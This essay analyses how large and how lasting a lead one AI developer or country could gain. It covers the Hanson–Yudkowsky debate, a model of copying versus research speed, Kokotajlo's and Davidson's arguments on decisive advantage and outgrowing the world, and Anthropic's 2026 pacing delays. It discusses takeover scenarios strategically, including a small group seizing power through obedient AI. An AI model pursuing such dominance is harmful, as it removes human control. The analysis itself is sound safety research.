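Yudkowsky thought an AI could outdo the rest of the world because people combine their knowledge so poorly. His example was a 1999 chess game between world champion Garry Kasparov and a team open to anyone on the internet. More than 50,000 people took part at least once, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have alone, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. The team's members could share their skill only by talking to each other, whereas a team of AIs could have copied the best player's skill to all the others. Yudkowsky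 later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, and added that this made the example much weaker evidence.

If he was right, knowledge would move almost freely within one AI project but only with difficulty between projects. A project could then use a discovery throughout its own work while its rivals were still trying to reproduce it. But this depends on the owner controlling the files, because a thief could copy a skill as perfectly as the AI can.

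### Architecture and content

Hanson traced the disagreement to a distinction between a system's architecture and its content. Architecture means the system's most important and least modular features, the ones hardest to change without changing everything else. Content means its many small, modular features. In an encyclopedia, the system of headings and cross-references would be architecture and the articles would be content.

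If AIs improve mostly by accumulating content, and many developers use similar architectures, each developer can add what others have found to its own system. The whole industry may then grow very fast, but it is hard to see how one project could get vastly ahead. If architecture matters most instead, and there are twenty powerful insights that each double a system's effectiveness, each insight helps its owner find the next, and all twenty together make the system about a million times as effective (2^20). Hanson added that even this would be nowhere near enough to take over the world, so Yudkowsky would have to assume many more insights, or stronger ones.

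If a millionfold improvement came from twenty equally valuable insights, a project with one more insight than its rivals would be twice as effective. If it came from 10,000 equally valuable discoveries, the project would need about 500 that nobody else had to get the same lead. A small group might well be first to one great insight, but it is unlikely to make hundreds of discoveries before anyone else, or to keep them all secret.

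However, large insights do not always stay local. Some are so easy to explain that a single article or employee can pass them on. Small improvements can be hard to copy if they depend on each other, as Rivkin showed, or on skills that nobody has written down. For one project to pull far ahead, its advances have to be large and its rivals have to be slow to acquire them.

Yudkowsky thought intelligence depended mostly on architecture, and that good architecture came mostly from deep insights. In his view, a well-designed AI could learn what it needed from a few programmers and later from data online, so it would have little reason to buy content from other AIs. As evidence, he pointed out that a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has mostly the same structure, yet only humans build rockets and computers. He also thought human reasoning had many visible flaws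 that a better design could correct.

Hanson granted that evolution had probably left room for better designs, but said this did not show how much they would add or how quickly anyone could find them. He saw AI research as endless rearrangements of a few old ideas in systems that knew very little. He had been a computer researcher for nine years, but said he relied here mostly on the economics of growth. Yudkowsky objected that those models treated minds as black boxes and excluded the possibility of redesigning their internal workings.

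### How the forecasts look in 2026

So far, Hanson has been closer to right about how knowledge passes between AI projects, while Yudkowsky has been closer to right about what kind of AI would work. Hanson thought that the first human-level machines would probably be emulations, which are computer copies of scanned human brains. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) points out that machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain scanning, which makes Hanson's picture of the future less relevant than it was in 2008.

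Hanson also admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts into a database by hand. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical architecture. Yudkowsky dismissed Cyc. Today's language models don't build on Cyc at all and are much closer to the approach Hanson called a fantasy. But Hanson told Yudkowsky that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what humanity already knows, and these models learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

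People still disagree about how much an AI needs the knowledge humans have accumulated. In 2017 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go better than any human without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that centuries of accumulated skill count for little. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to make fast progress without that accumulated skill. DeepMind's later program for the more complicated video game StarCraft II began by imitating human players.

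Hanson has mostly been right so far about shared standards. He argued in 2008 that new technologies start out in a confusing variety of styles and then converge. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network design, and most leading language models now use some version of it. Many systems that handle images and speech do too, so an improvement made for one purpose often helps with another. Yudkowsky had said that improvements would stay with the project that made them if AI projects remained as different from each other as they were in 2008, but the projects have become much more alike.

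The record on learned content is more mixed. A developer can take an open-weight model, one whose learned parameters anyone can download, and adapt it to a new task for far less than it cost to train. Researchers have connected language models to separately trained image models. They can sometimes combine two versions of a model by averaging their parameters, though this generally works only if both versions were trained from the same earlier model. No one can easily copy a fact from one network into another that was trained separately. In that respect Yudkowsky's apple example has held up fairly well. Companies often get around the problem by training on similar data, as he expected, or by training one model on another's answers.

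Yudkowsky's biggest error was about computing power. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's, and he mocked the idea of building AI by running neural networks on an expensive supercomputer. Hanson said in 2011 that AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. The image-recognition program AlexNet did this a year later by training a fairly old type of neural network on graphics chips. Developers now train their best models in huge data centres, but they have also found much better algorithms, so hardware explains only part of the progress.

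AI research now needs so much computing power that a small team can no longer expect to overtake the rest of the world. It would first have to obtain many thousands of chips, which takes time and is hard to hide. But the need for chips can also keep an advance local. Two groups cannot use the same chips at once, as they can the same ideas, so a follower that learns everything the leader knows may still lack the machines to use it.

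This is one reason only a few companies develop the most capable models. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky described quite this situation. Hanson imagined a large community of developers, and his own list implies that a few competitors with very unequal resources should have wider gaps between them. Even so, several companies remain fairly close while their models do a growing share of their AI research. This counts against Yudkowsky's expectation that one AI would take off before the world had many AIs able to do such work. The evidence is not conclusive, because people still direct much of the research, and Yudkowsky expected the great leap only once an AI could keep improving without them.

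The AI researcher Paul Christiano has since argued for gradual change, though *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff. Christiano argues that before anyone builds an AI that is great at improving itself, someone will build one that is mediocre at it. He doubts that the leap from chimpanzees to humans is a good guide, because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent things. AI companies, by contrast, try to make useful products, so they are unlikely to overlook a simple change that would make those products ten times better.

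If Christiano is right, rivals will have time to copy the mediocre version before the great one exists, but they could still fall far behind even if progress is gradual. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in an article in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society. A competitor one year behind would be at 5 when the leader reached 15, and few people would care, but it would be at 66 when the leader reached 200.

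## How the speed of copying sets the size of a lead

Alexander's imaginary competitor stays exactly one year behind. A real follower's delay can change, because it depends on how quickly the follower copies and how quickly both groups do their own research. A small model illustrates how these speeds interact, using round numbers that don't describe any real pair of companies.

### A model of the gap

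Let D be the natural logarithm of the leader's capability divided by the follower's. D is 0 when they are level, 0.69 when the leader is twice as capable and 1.39 when it is four times as capable. Each year, the leader's own research adds rL to the logarithm of its capability, and the follower's own research adds rF to the logarithm of the follower's. The follower also copies, and it gains more from copying when it is further behind. If c is the copying rate,

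change in D per year = rL − rF − c × D

When the gap is small, there is little to copy, and the leader's faster research widens it. As the gap grows, the follower gains more from copying each year, until this fully makes up for its slower research. The gap then settles at

D = (rL − rF) / c

Suppose rL is 1.1, rF is 0.55 and c is 1, so the leader's capability triples every year. D settles at 0.55, which makes the leader 1.7 times as capable as the follower (e^0.55). The leader is then half a year ahead, because it takes half a year to add 0.55 to the logarithm of its capability. From then on, both groups triple their capability every year, although the follower's own research alone would multiply its capability by only 1.7 a year.

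The extra lead from a sudden advance shrinks at the copying rate, c. If the leader in this example doubles its capability overnight, half of the extra gap in D disappears within about eight months. If c were 10, half would disappear in 25 days. Without any copying, the extra gap would never close, and the leader's faster research would multiply the ratio by a further factor of 1.7 every year.

### When research speeds up

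If AI systems take over much of the work and make both groups' own research ten times as fast, the effect on the lead depends on whether copying speeds up too.

| | Leader's capability relative to follower's | Time lead |
|---|---|---|
| Original speeds | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Research ten times as fast, copying unchanged | 245 | 6 months |
| Research and copying both ten times as fast | 1.7 | 18 days |

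If the speed of copying doesn't change, the gap takes several years to settle. On the day research speeds up, the leader is still only 1.7 times ahead, and the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level drops from six months to about one. This time lead then grows back to six months as the leader pulls further ahead. After three months the leader is about 5 times ahead, so a short burst of fast research would end long before the leader was 245 times ahead.

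A smaller acceleration has already begun. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that capabilities at the American AI company Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), as quoted in the blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought AI doing AI research probably caused most of the increase. If both groups' research doubles in speed and copying does not, the ratio in the model rises from 1.7 to 3 and the time lead stays at half a year. If only the leader's research doubles in speed, the ratio rises to 5.2 and the time lead to nine months.

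In the model, a follower twice as far behind gains twice as much from copying. This may be too generous, because a follower that is far behind may lack the absorptive capacity to understand much of the leader's latest work. Suppose copying can add at most 1 a year to the logarithm of the follower's capability. At the original speeds this limit makes no difference, since the follower needs only 0.55 a year from copying to keep pace. When research is ten times as fast, the follower needs 5.5 a year, so D keeps growing by 4.5 a year.

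### Whether a lead of a few months could be decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a single AI project could get one even if progress was gradual. Many people doubted this because they thought rivals would always be close behind. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's expectation that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast, and still put the chance that one project would become able to take over the world at 30 percent or more.

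Kokotajlo's argument starts with how quickly weapons used to become obsolete. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were soon obsolete themselves. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910 about nine times out of ten. If so, a country that had pulled 30 years ahead during the industrial era could have conquered the world. If technology advanced 10 to 100 times faster, the same progress would take only 0.3 to 3 years.

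The project also would not have to make more discoveries than everyone else combined to lead. Suppose the world has published 1,000 useful discoveries, the leading project has kept another 60 to itself, and the next has kept another 40. The leader can use 1,060 discoveries and its closest rival can use 1,040, even if the leader made very few of the published ones.

Kokotajlo thought such a project could keep its secrets because research would speed up much more than leaks and spying. People would still work in the same kinds of companies and governments and use much the same internet. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, and still finished its own bomb four years after the Americans. The project also would not have to sell its discoveries quickly, since investors already tolerated years of losses. Kokotajlo argued that one project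 leaks far less than a whole economy, such as Britain's, which tried and failed to keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad.

The historical comparison is the weakest part, because no country ever got 30 years ahead of all the others. Kokotajlo also overstated the equivalent lead. He imagined a one-year lead shrinking to six months and compared the remaining six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast, six months would correspond to 5 to 50 years, and it would take progress at least 60 times as fast to make it 30 years.

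### The step Kokotajlo withdrew

Kokotajlo later withdrew a different step in his argument, the assumption that a project with a lead of some months or years could probably keep it while everything sped up. He had confused a lead measured in secret discoveries with a lead measured in time.

Suppose a leading group gains 100 discoveries a year, 90 from public research and 10 of its own that it keeps secret, while its rival gains only the 90 public ones. A leader with 270 secret discoveries is three years ahead, since the rival gains 90 a year. If public and secret research both become ten times as fast, the rival gains 900 a year, and the same 270 discoveries put the leader less than four months ahead. After a year at the new speed, the leader has 370 secret discoveries and is about five months ahead. It would need 2,700 to be three years ahead again, which would take about another 23 years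 at 100 a year.

Faster progress shortens the time lead a project needs for a decisive advantage, but it also shortens the lead the project has. The leader can keep its time lead from shrinking only if it makes a large part of the progress itself. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret and gets nothing from outside, the leader's time lead stays the same while its lead in discoveries grows. Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was possible, and guessed that a company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of several years of rapid progress would probably get one.

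In the gap model, public discoveries add the same amount to both groups' growth, so they shorten the time lead but leave the settled ratio unchanged. If public research adds another 1.1 a year to each group's growth at the original speeds, the leader is still 1.7 times ahead, but its lead falls from six months to three.

### Which lead gives power

A capability lead is an advantage in what a side can do today, which matters in a fight that takes place today. Kokotajlo came to think that a lead in ideas might be a better guide to power than a lead in time. But an advantage often takes time to use. Suppose a company designs a new weapon and needs a year to build the factory for it. A rival six months behind will start its own factory six months later, so the company will have the weapon to itself for at most six months. But if the advance is a program that can immediately break into the rival's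 computers, a lead of 18 days might be enough.

A large ratio can also mean little outside the activity it measures. A company whose software does research 245 times as well as its rival's does not have 245 times as many factories, soldiers or allies. Even an overwhelming weapon does not by itself give a country control of the world. For four years only the United States had atomic bombs, and it did not gain such control. But it never tried, so the case doesn't show whether it could have.

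Whether a lead is decisive therefore depends on how large it is in the abilities that matter and whether it lasts long enough for its holder to use it. Fast research with slow copying is the most dangerous combination because it produces a large ratio that lasts. If copying keeps up with research, both the ratio and the time lead stay small.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A country that leads in AI might also come to dominate without fighting anyone, by growing until everyone else's economy is tiny by comparison. Tom Davidson considers this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Ordinary growth doesn't have this effect. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both double every 30 years, the American economy remains eight times as large.

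Davidson argues that growth would speed up once machines could do both mental and physical work, because a country could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. He illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

where Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. Each country's growth rate is then proportional to its size. Suppose one country starts with an output of 60 and grows by 3 percent a year, while another starts with 40 and grows by 2 percent. After 20 years they produce 150 and 67, after 30 years 600 and 100, and after 33 years 6,000 and 118. The larger country's share has risen from 60 percent to 98. Its output would become infinite a few months later, so the equation can't hold for long, but the gap is already enormous by then. Most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth nearly this much.

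Trade makes the argument harder because countries that trade grow together. A country would need more than half of the world's output to outgrow the rest, and the United States has about 25 percent. Davidson thinks it could pass half, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A 25 percent share can't rise eightfold, but if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would be about 73 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of the world's output.

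No country makes everything it needs, so a sudden break in trade might leave the United States, for example, without essential machines for making chips. Davidson imagines that a break might cut every country's output to a third for a while, but that a country with more than half of total output before the break would still have more than half after it. If economies were doubling every few weeks, they would soon make up the loss. The country could also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten a break to get better terms.

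Davidson is fairly convinced by the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting what others had developed. A country that sells robots can't stop its customers from taking one apart. AI would also create reasons to spread technology, because most factories, raw materials and workers are outside the country that leads in AI. An American AI might show workers in Germany how to make robots in existing factories, and those robots would then build the next generation there. Competing American companies would all want such business, so their government would have to stop them to keep the technology from spreading.

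Davidson's equation can include copying in the same way as the gap model. Suppose the leader's economy is 10 percent larger than the follower's, and copying closes a tenth of the gap each year. If size alone makes the follower grow by 5 percent a year, the leader grows by 5.5 percent. That widens the gap by half a percentage point a year, while copying removes about one point, so the follower catches up. Once the follower's growth has risen to 20 percent and the leader's to 22 percent, the gap widens by two points a year and copying still removes only one. So when two countries are similar in size, the larger one starts to pull away roughly when the growth rate exceeds the copying rate. If AI also speeds up copying, growth has to be faster before the larger country pulls away.

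Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would make this effort, because it would mean refusing profitable sales and making friendly democracies poorer. He thinks the most likely case is the United States and its allies acting together against authoritarian countries by extending their existing export controls on AI chips. Partners in such an alliance might worry about the precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Another possibility is that a small group seizes power and uses obedient AI systems to control trade.

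A single company would find it even harder. Davidson puts the world's productive buildings and equipment at about $400 trillion. A company that acquired $1 trillion of its own and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months, perhaps before a rival matched its AI. But Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year for the period just after human-level AI, and at that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months. He has since said that doubling might become fast enough once AI had also greatly improved its own software. A company could at least decide more easily than a country not to share its technology.

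### Why copying might not keep up

Kokotajlo's point about leaks is a reason to expect AI to speed up copying less than research. Even if AI makes a year's worth of discoveries in a month, engineers will change jobs no more often, spies will still need time to win trust, and companies will still need months to build a data centre. But AI can also speed up some copying, for example by reading everything a rival publishes or trying many guesses about how its product works. Copying will probably speed up nearly as much as research where it depends only on software, but less where it depends on people and buildings.

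Improvements made by AI may also be harder to pass on. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that an AI's changes to itself would be of little use to an AI with a different design. Fewer people would know about them, too. A rival can learn why a method works by hiring an engineer who remembers, but it can't hire another company's AI. If nobody at the leading company understands the method, no employee can reveal it in conversation. However, a thief who copied the AI's files could use the improvement without understanding it.

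A leader that shuts itself off to prevent copying also loses the gains from trade. Davidson thinks these would be very large, since an AI company has mental work to sell and needs other people's factories and materials. The 2008 case assumes a single AI that needs nobody else, so this problem doesn't arise. A leader that needs suppliers has to show them part of what it knows, and they may supply its rivals too.

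### Slower copying among American firms

Something like a fall in the copying rate may already have happened in the American economy. Since about 1980, a few large firms have taken a growing share of sales in many industries, and people have started fewer new firms. *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?* (Akcigit and Ates, 2023) uses a model of competing firms to compare possible causes of these changes.

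In each industry of the model, a leader and a follower both do research, and occasionally the follower acquires the leader's technology and draws level. They compete hardest when they are level, because a small improvement then wins a lot of business. If followers learn from leaders less often, more industries end up with a leader far ahead. The follower sees little hope of catching up and does less research. The leader is then less likely to be caught, so it may do less research too. It can also charge higher prices, and newcomers are less likely to enter.

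Akcigit and Ates started with conditions like those of 1980 and changed four things, first separately and then together: corporate taxes, research subsidies, the cost of starting a firm, and the rate at which followers learn from leaders. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, slower learning explained at least half of each trend they considered and more than 70 percent of most. The other causes rarely explained more than 10 percent. The trends include a rise in profits from about 6 to 12 percent of national income between 1980 and the early 2010s. Since 2002, productivity has grown by about 3 percent a year at leading firms in rich countries and by less than 1 percent at the rest, which widens the gap between them by at least a fifth every ten years.

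One suspected cause is the use of patents to block competitors. The largest 1 percent of firms produced 35 percent of patents in 1980 and 60 percent by the 2010s. Their share of purchased patents rose from 30 to 65 percent, and in some cases a large firm seems to have bought a patent only to keep anyone from using it. *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023) similarly attributes the slowdown mainly to distortions of competition that impair the spread of knowledge and technology.

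Akcigit and Ates inferred the slower learning from its supposed effects, which weakens this evidence. Their model includes only four causes, so any other cause that holds followers back could look like slower learning. Some economists think large firms got ahead because they could spread the cost of software and data over more sales. Others blame weaker unions, stricter regulation or a shortage of big new ideas.

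More direct measurements conflict. Lucking and colleagues found that the amount firms gained from the research of others working on similar technologies had barely changed by 2015, while Kwon and colleagues found that patent citations had become more local. But Lucking and colleagues measured an average across listed companies, which would hardly move if leading firms were learning more from each other while the rest learned less from them.

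If Akcigit and Ates are right, the gap model leaves out an important effect of copying, because rL and rF depend on c. If both groups keep researching at their original speeds, halving the copying rate raises the ratio from 1.7 to 3. If the discouraged follower also cuts its research from 0.55 to 0.3 a year, the ratio rises to 5. If the leader then relaxes and cuts its own from 1.1 to 0.8, the ratio falls to 2.7, and both groups improve more slowly than before.

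### When the leader slows down

Whoever leads in AI may want to slow down so that safety research can catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, because slowing more would let those countries pull ahead. Qian quotes this argument in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and adds that nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough.

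In the gap model, Amodei's limit is exact only if the follower copies nothing. The table shows three followers that differ in how much of their progress is their own. Each is half a year behind a leader that is 1.7 times as capable.

| Follower's own research, per year | Copying rate, per year | If the leader stops, follower draws level after | If the leader halves its research |
|---|---|---|---|
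| 1.1 | 0 | 6 months | Follower draws level after a year, then overtakes |
| 0.55 | 1 | 8 months | Gap shrinks towards zero |
| 0.11 | 1.8 | 15 months | Leader stays about 1.3 times ahead |

Once the followers catch up with a leader that has stopped, the first continues to triple its capability every year, while the third has nobody left to copy and improves by only 12 percent a year. The length of a lead is therefore a poor guide to how long the leader can safely pause.

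ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* applies similar reasoning to China. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely, and concludes that the United States could slow down and probably keep its lead. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts that China would push the frontier very far on its own. The danger is that a Chinese company that copies because it is easy might do much more of its own research once there was less to copy.

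A leader can also continue its research but release its models later. Suppose it holds each model back for an extra six months, and followers can learn only from released models. In the gap model, a follower eventually ends up half a year behind the leader's newest released model and a full year behind its best secret one. Customers see the same gap as before, but the leader's actual lead has doubled. If followers learn through spies, new recruits or conversations at parties, delaying releases slows them much less.

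Waiting is riskier for a company whose closest rivals do a lot of their own research. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers. This can lower rL and raise rF even after the pause ends. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (reported in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*).

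Copying also affects whether a leader that slows down delays dangerous systems worldwide. If followers depend heavily on the leader's work, they slow down too, and the systems arrive later everywhere. If followers copy little, the systems arrive at about the same time as they would have anyway, and the leader has mainly changed who builds them first.

### Six weeks that cost a few days

Tech Trenches notes that by late October 2026 Anthropic had decided to postpone pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model. On 30 November the company put the delay at six weeks or more. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that Amodei considered this substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, estimated that the postponement would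 delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The estimate is so small mainly because Anthropic's researchers keep working with existing models during the six weeks they wait for the new one. If the new model would have made their research 6 percent faster, the delay would set them back about two and a half days. If it would have doubled their speed, the delay would set them back three weeks. If all research stopped, they would lose the full six weeks.

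Another reason is that researchers can make up some of the lost time. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how forecasters treat better algorithms as equivalent to extra training compute. Researchers who find better algorithms during the six weeks can use them in the postponed training run, which then produces a better model. Chips that would have trained the model may also be free for experiments in the meantime.

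A delay has a much larger effect if it repeatedly interrupts the use of AI to improve AI. Anthropic said that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable, and Amodei proposed that the law require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates the effect of both delays.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
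|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A 14-day wait has several times the effect of a single six-week delay because researchers always work with tools that are two weeks older. This delays the next model, which then has to wait too. The figures for the longer period assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. If companies could use minor updates at once, the delay would be shorter. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

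Lifland favours an international agreement because he believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. That conclusion depends both on how hard it is to make AI safe and on how fast others copy.

The estimate of two to three days and Amodei's view that the delay is substantial can both be right. Two to three days is less than 2 percent of a six-month research lead. But Anthropic's customers and any rival planning to copy the new model may wait the full six weeks for it.

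## How much of AI developers' progress is shared

A delay at one AI developer slows the others more if they owe more of their progress to it. Economists who studied ordinary firms had to use research spending as a stand-in for knowledge. AI developers are easier to compare in one respect, because their models are scored on the same tests and outsiders can often estimate the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If two developers use the same compute and one gets a much better model, that developer probably had better methods or better data.

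### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied this idea to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects, and fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + b × log10(c) + period + developer + remainder

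Here y is the fraction of questions a model gets right, corrected for guessing, and c is its training compute. Models are grouped by release date into three periods of nine to twelve months. The period term is the same for all models in a period and measures shared progress. The developer term is the same for all models from one company, and the remainder is specific to each model.

The left side of the equation, called the log-odds, is 0 when a model gets half the questions right. The estimate of b is 0.79, so a model that scores 50 percent would score about 69 percent with ten times the compute.

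The other terms can be converted into compute too. The term for the last period, in late 2024, is 0.692 higher than the term for the first, in early 2023. To make up that difference with compute alone, a developer in early 2023 would have needed 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5, times as much compute to reach the same score as a developer in late 2024.

The same conversion shows how efficiently each company uses compute, relative to small and little-known developers. This factor, the "secret sauce" of the paper's title, ranges from 2.3 for the Chinese company DeepSeek to about 61 for Microsoft and Nvidia.

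Even so, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30 percent. The best of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85 percent and had, by their figures, about 5,000 times the training compute. The table breaks down the increase in log-odds.

| Source of the increase | Change in log-odds |
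|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Difference between OpenAI and Meta | +0.3 |
| Specific to the two models | −1.3 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 |

Compute alone would predict a larger increase than the one observed, because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its size. The researchers conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead for long without better access to compute.

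Methods mattered more for small models. Among the leading developers, the compute needed to score 15 percent fell by a factor of 50. Shared and proprietary improvements contributed about equally to that drop. Including smaller developers raises the factor to nearly 8,000.

### What counts as a secret

A developer's advantage in this regression may come partly from another developer's models, because Mertens and colleagues count "teacher models" as part of the secret sauce. Microsoft, for example, trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by OpenAI's models, so some of its factor of 61 is outside knowledge, although the regression attributes all of it to Microsoft.

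Using a teacher can also make a model's training compute look lower than it was. The smallest model to score 15 percent was Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and retraining the smaller version on the original's outputs. Minitron's compute figure seems to cover only the retraining, so part of the 50-fold saving comes from leaving out compute that Nvidia had already used on the larger model.

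The developer effects are also least certain where secrecy matters most. The estimates imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI use compute roughly 9 to 13 times as efficiently as small developers, but none of the three advantages is statistically distinguishable from zero. Within a single company, after adjusting for compute and release date, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, a spread that would not appear if the company used one secret recipe for all its models.

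Shared progress was probably real, but the estimated factor of 7.5 is uncertain, and its size depends heavily on which models and tests are used. All of the gain came between the first and second periods, and none between the second and third. Applying the same formula to the coefficients for the ten leading developers gives a factor of about 51 for the larger half of their models and 1.7 for the smaller half. The factor of 1.7 is not distinguishable from no progress. On a test of hard mathematics problems, the factor for the full sample is 11.

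Some of the shared progress may not be spillover, either. The period term includes whatever improved for all developers at once, which could have happened because they bought similar data, made the same discovery separately, or learned to train for the same kind of test.

The study also finds that, across models, developer effects explain 14 to 18 percent of the differences in scores, while shared progress explains only 3 to 10 percent. These percentages don't measure how much each contributes to progress. If a published article let every developer halve its compute on the same day, it would produce all of that day's progress but explain none of the differences between developers. The regressions on ordinary firms also missed knowledge that reached every firm at once.

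The 80 to 90 percent attributed to compute also rests partly on guesswork. Companies don't disclose the compute used for their largest closed models, so for 16 models, including GPT-4.5, the researchers used estimates from a website. They put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 operations, eight times the estimate, also speculative, that the research organisation Epoch AI gives for xAI's later Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 really used a tenth as much, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, and most of GPT-4.5's puzzling underperformance would disappear. Compute remained the main driver when the researchers left out all 16 models, but leaving them out also removed most of the frontier they wanted to explain.

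### Compute or algorithms

By contrast, Anthropic's chief science officer later wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is less than a fortieth of what Mertens and colleagues assumed for GPT-4.5, a much weaker model. Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high.

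The two accounts cover different models. Mertens and colleagues included models only up to March 2025 and left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train these models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. When the researchers added the ten models back, compute mattered less at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

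Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models show how much that later stage can add. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, lists them. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
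|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but still scored 12 points below o3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi infers from similar data that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining. The reinforcement learning behind these gains also takes compute, but a study that leaves out reasoning models misses most of the gains.

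Part of the disagreement therefore comes from covering different periods and types of model, but some of it is real. If frontier developers can make much better models with far less compute than GPT-4.5 supposedly took, more compute per training run is not the only way to stay ahead. Kaplan's account is the better guide for 2025 and 2026, since Kaplan knows Anthropic's true figures, while Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outsiders' estimates. But it covers only one company. According to a second report by IT之家, Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data.

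Compute also helps produce the algorithms, because researchers test ideas by running experiments, which can take far more chips than the final training run. METR concluded that growth in training compute did not explain why Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, as AP reported, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. In one version of Tadepalli's argument, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. A rival that learned all of Anthropic's current methods would still lack the chips to find the next ones as quickly.

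Dividing progress between compute and algorithms is also somewhat arbitrary, because some methods work better at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives an invented example in which a new design saves only about 10 percent of the compute on a small training run but three-quarters on a run 100,000 times as large. A developer that adopts the design and then expands its runs gets a gain that neither step would have produced alone.

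### How much of the algorithmic progress is public

Kaplan's statement does not show how much of Anthropic's algorithmic progress came from outside. One approach is to compare estimates of total algorithmic progress with estimates of the part that everyone shares.

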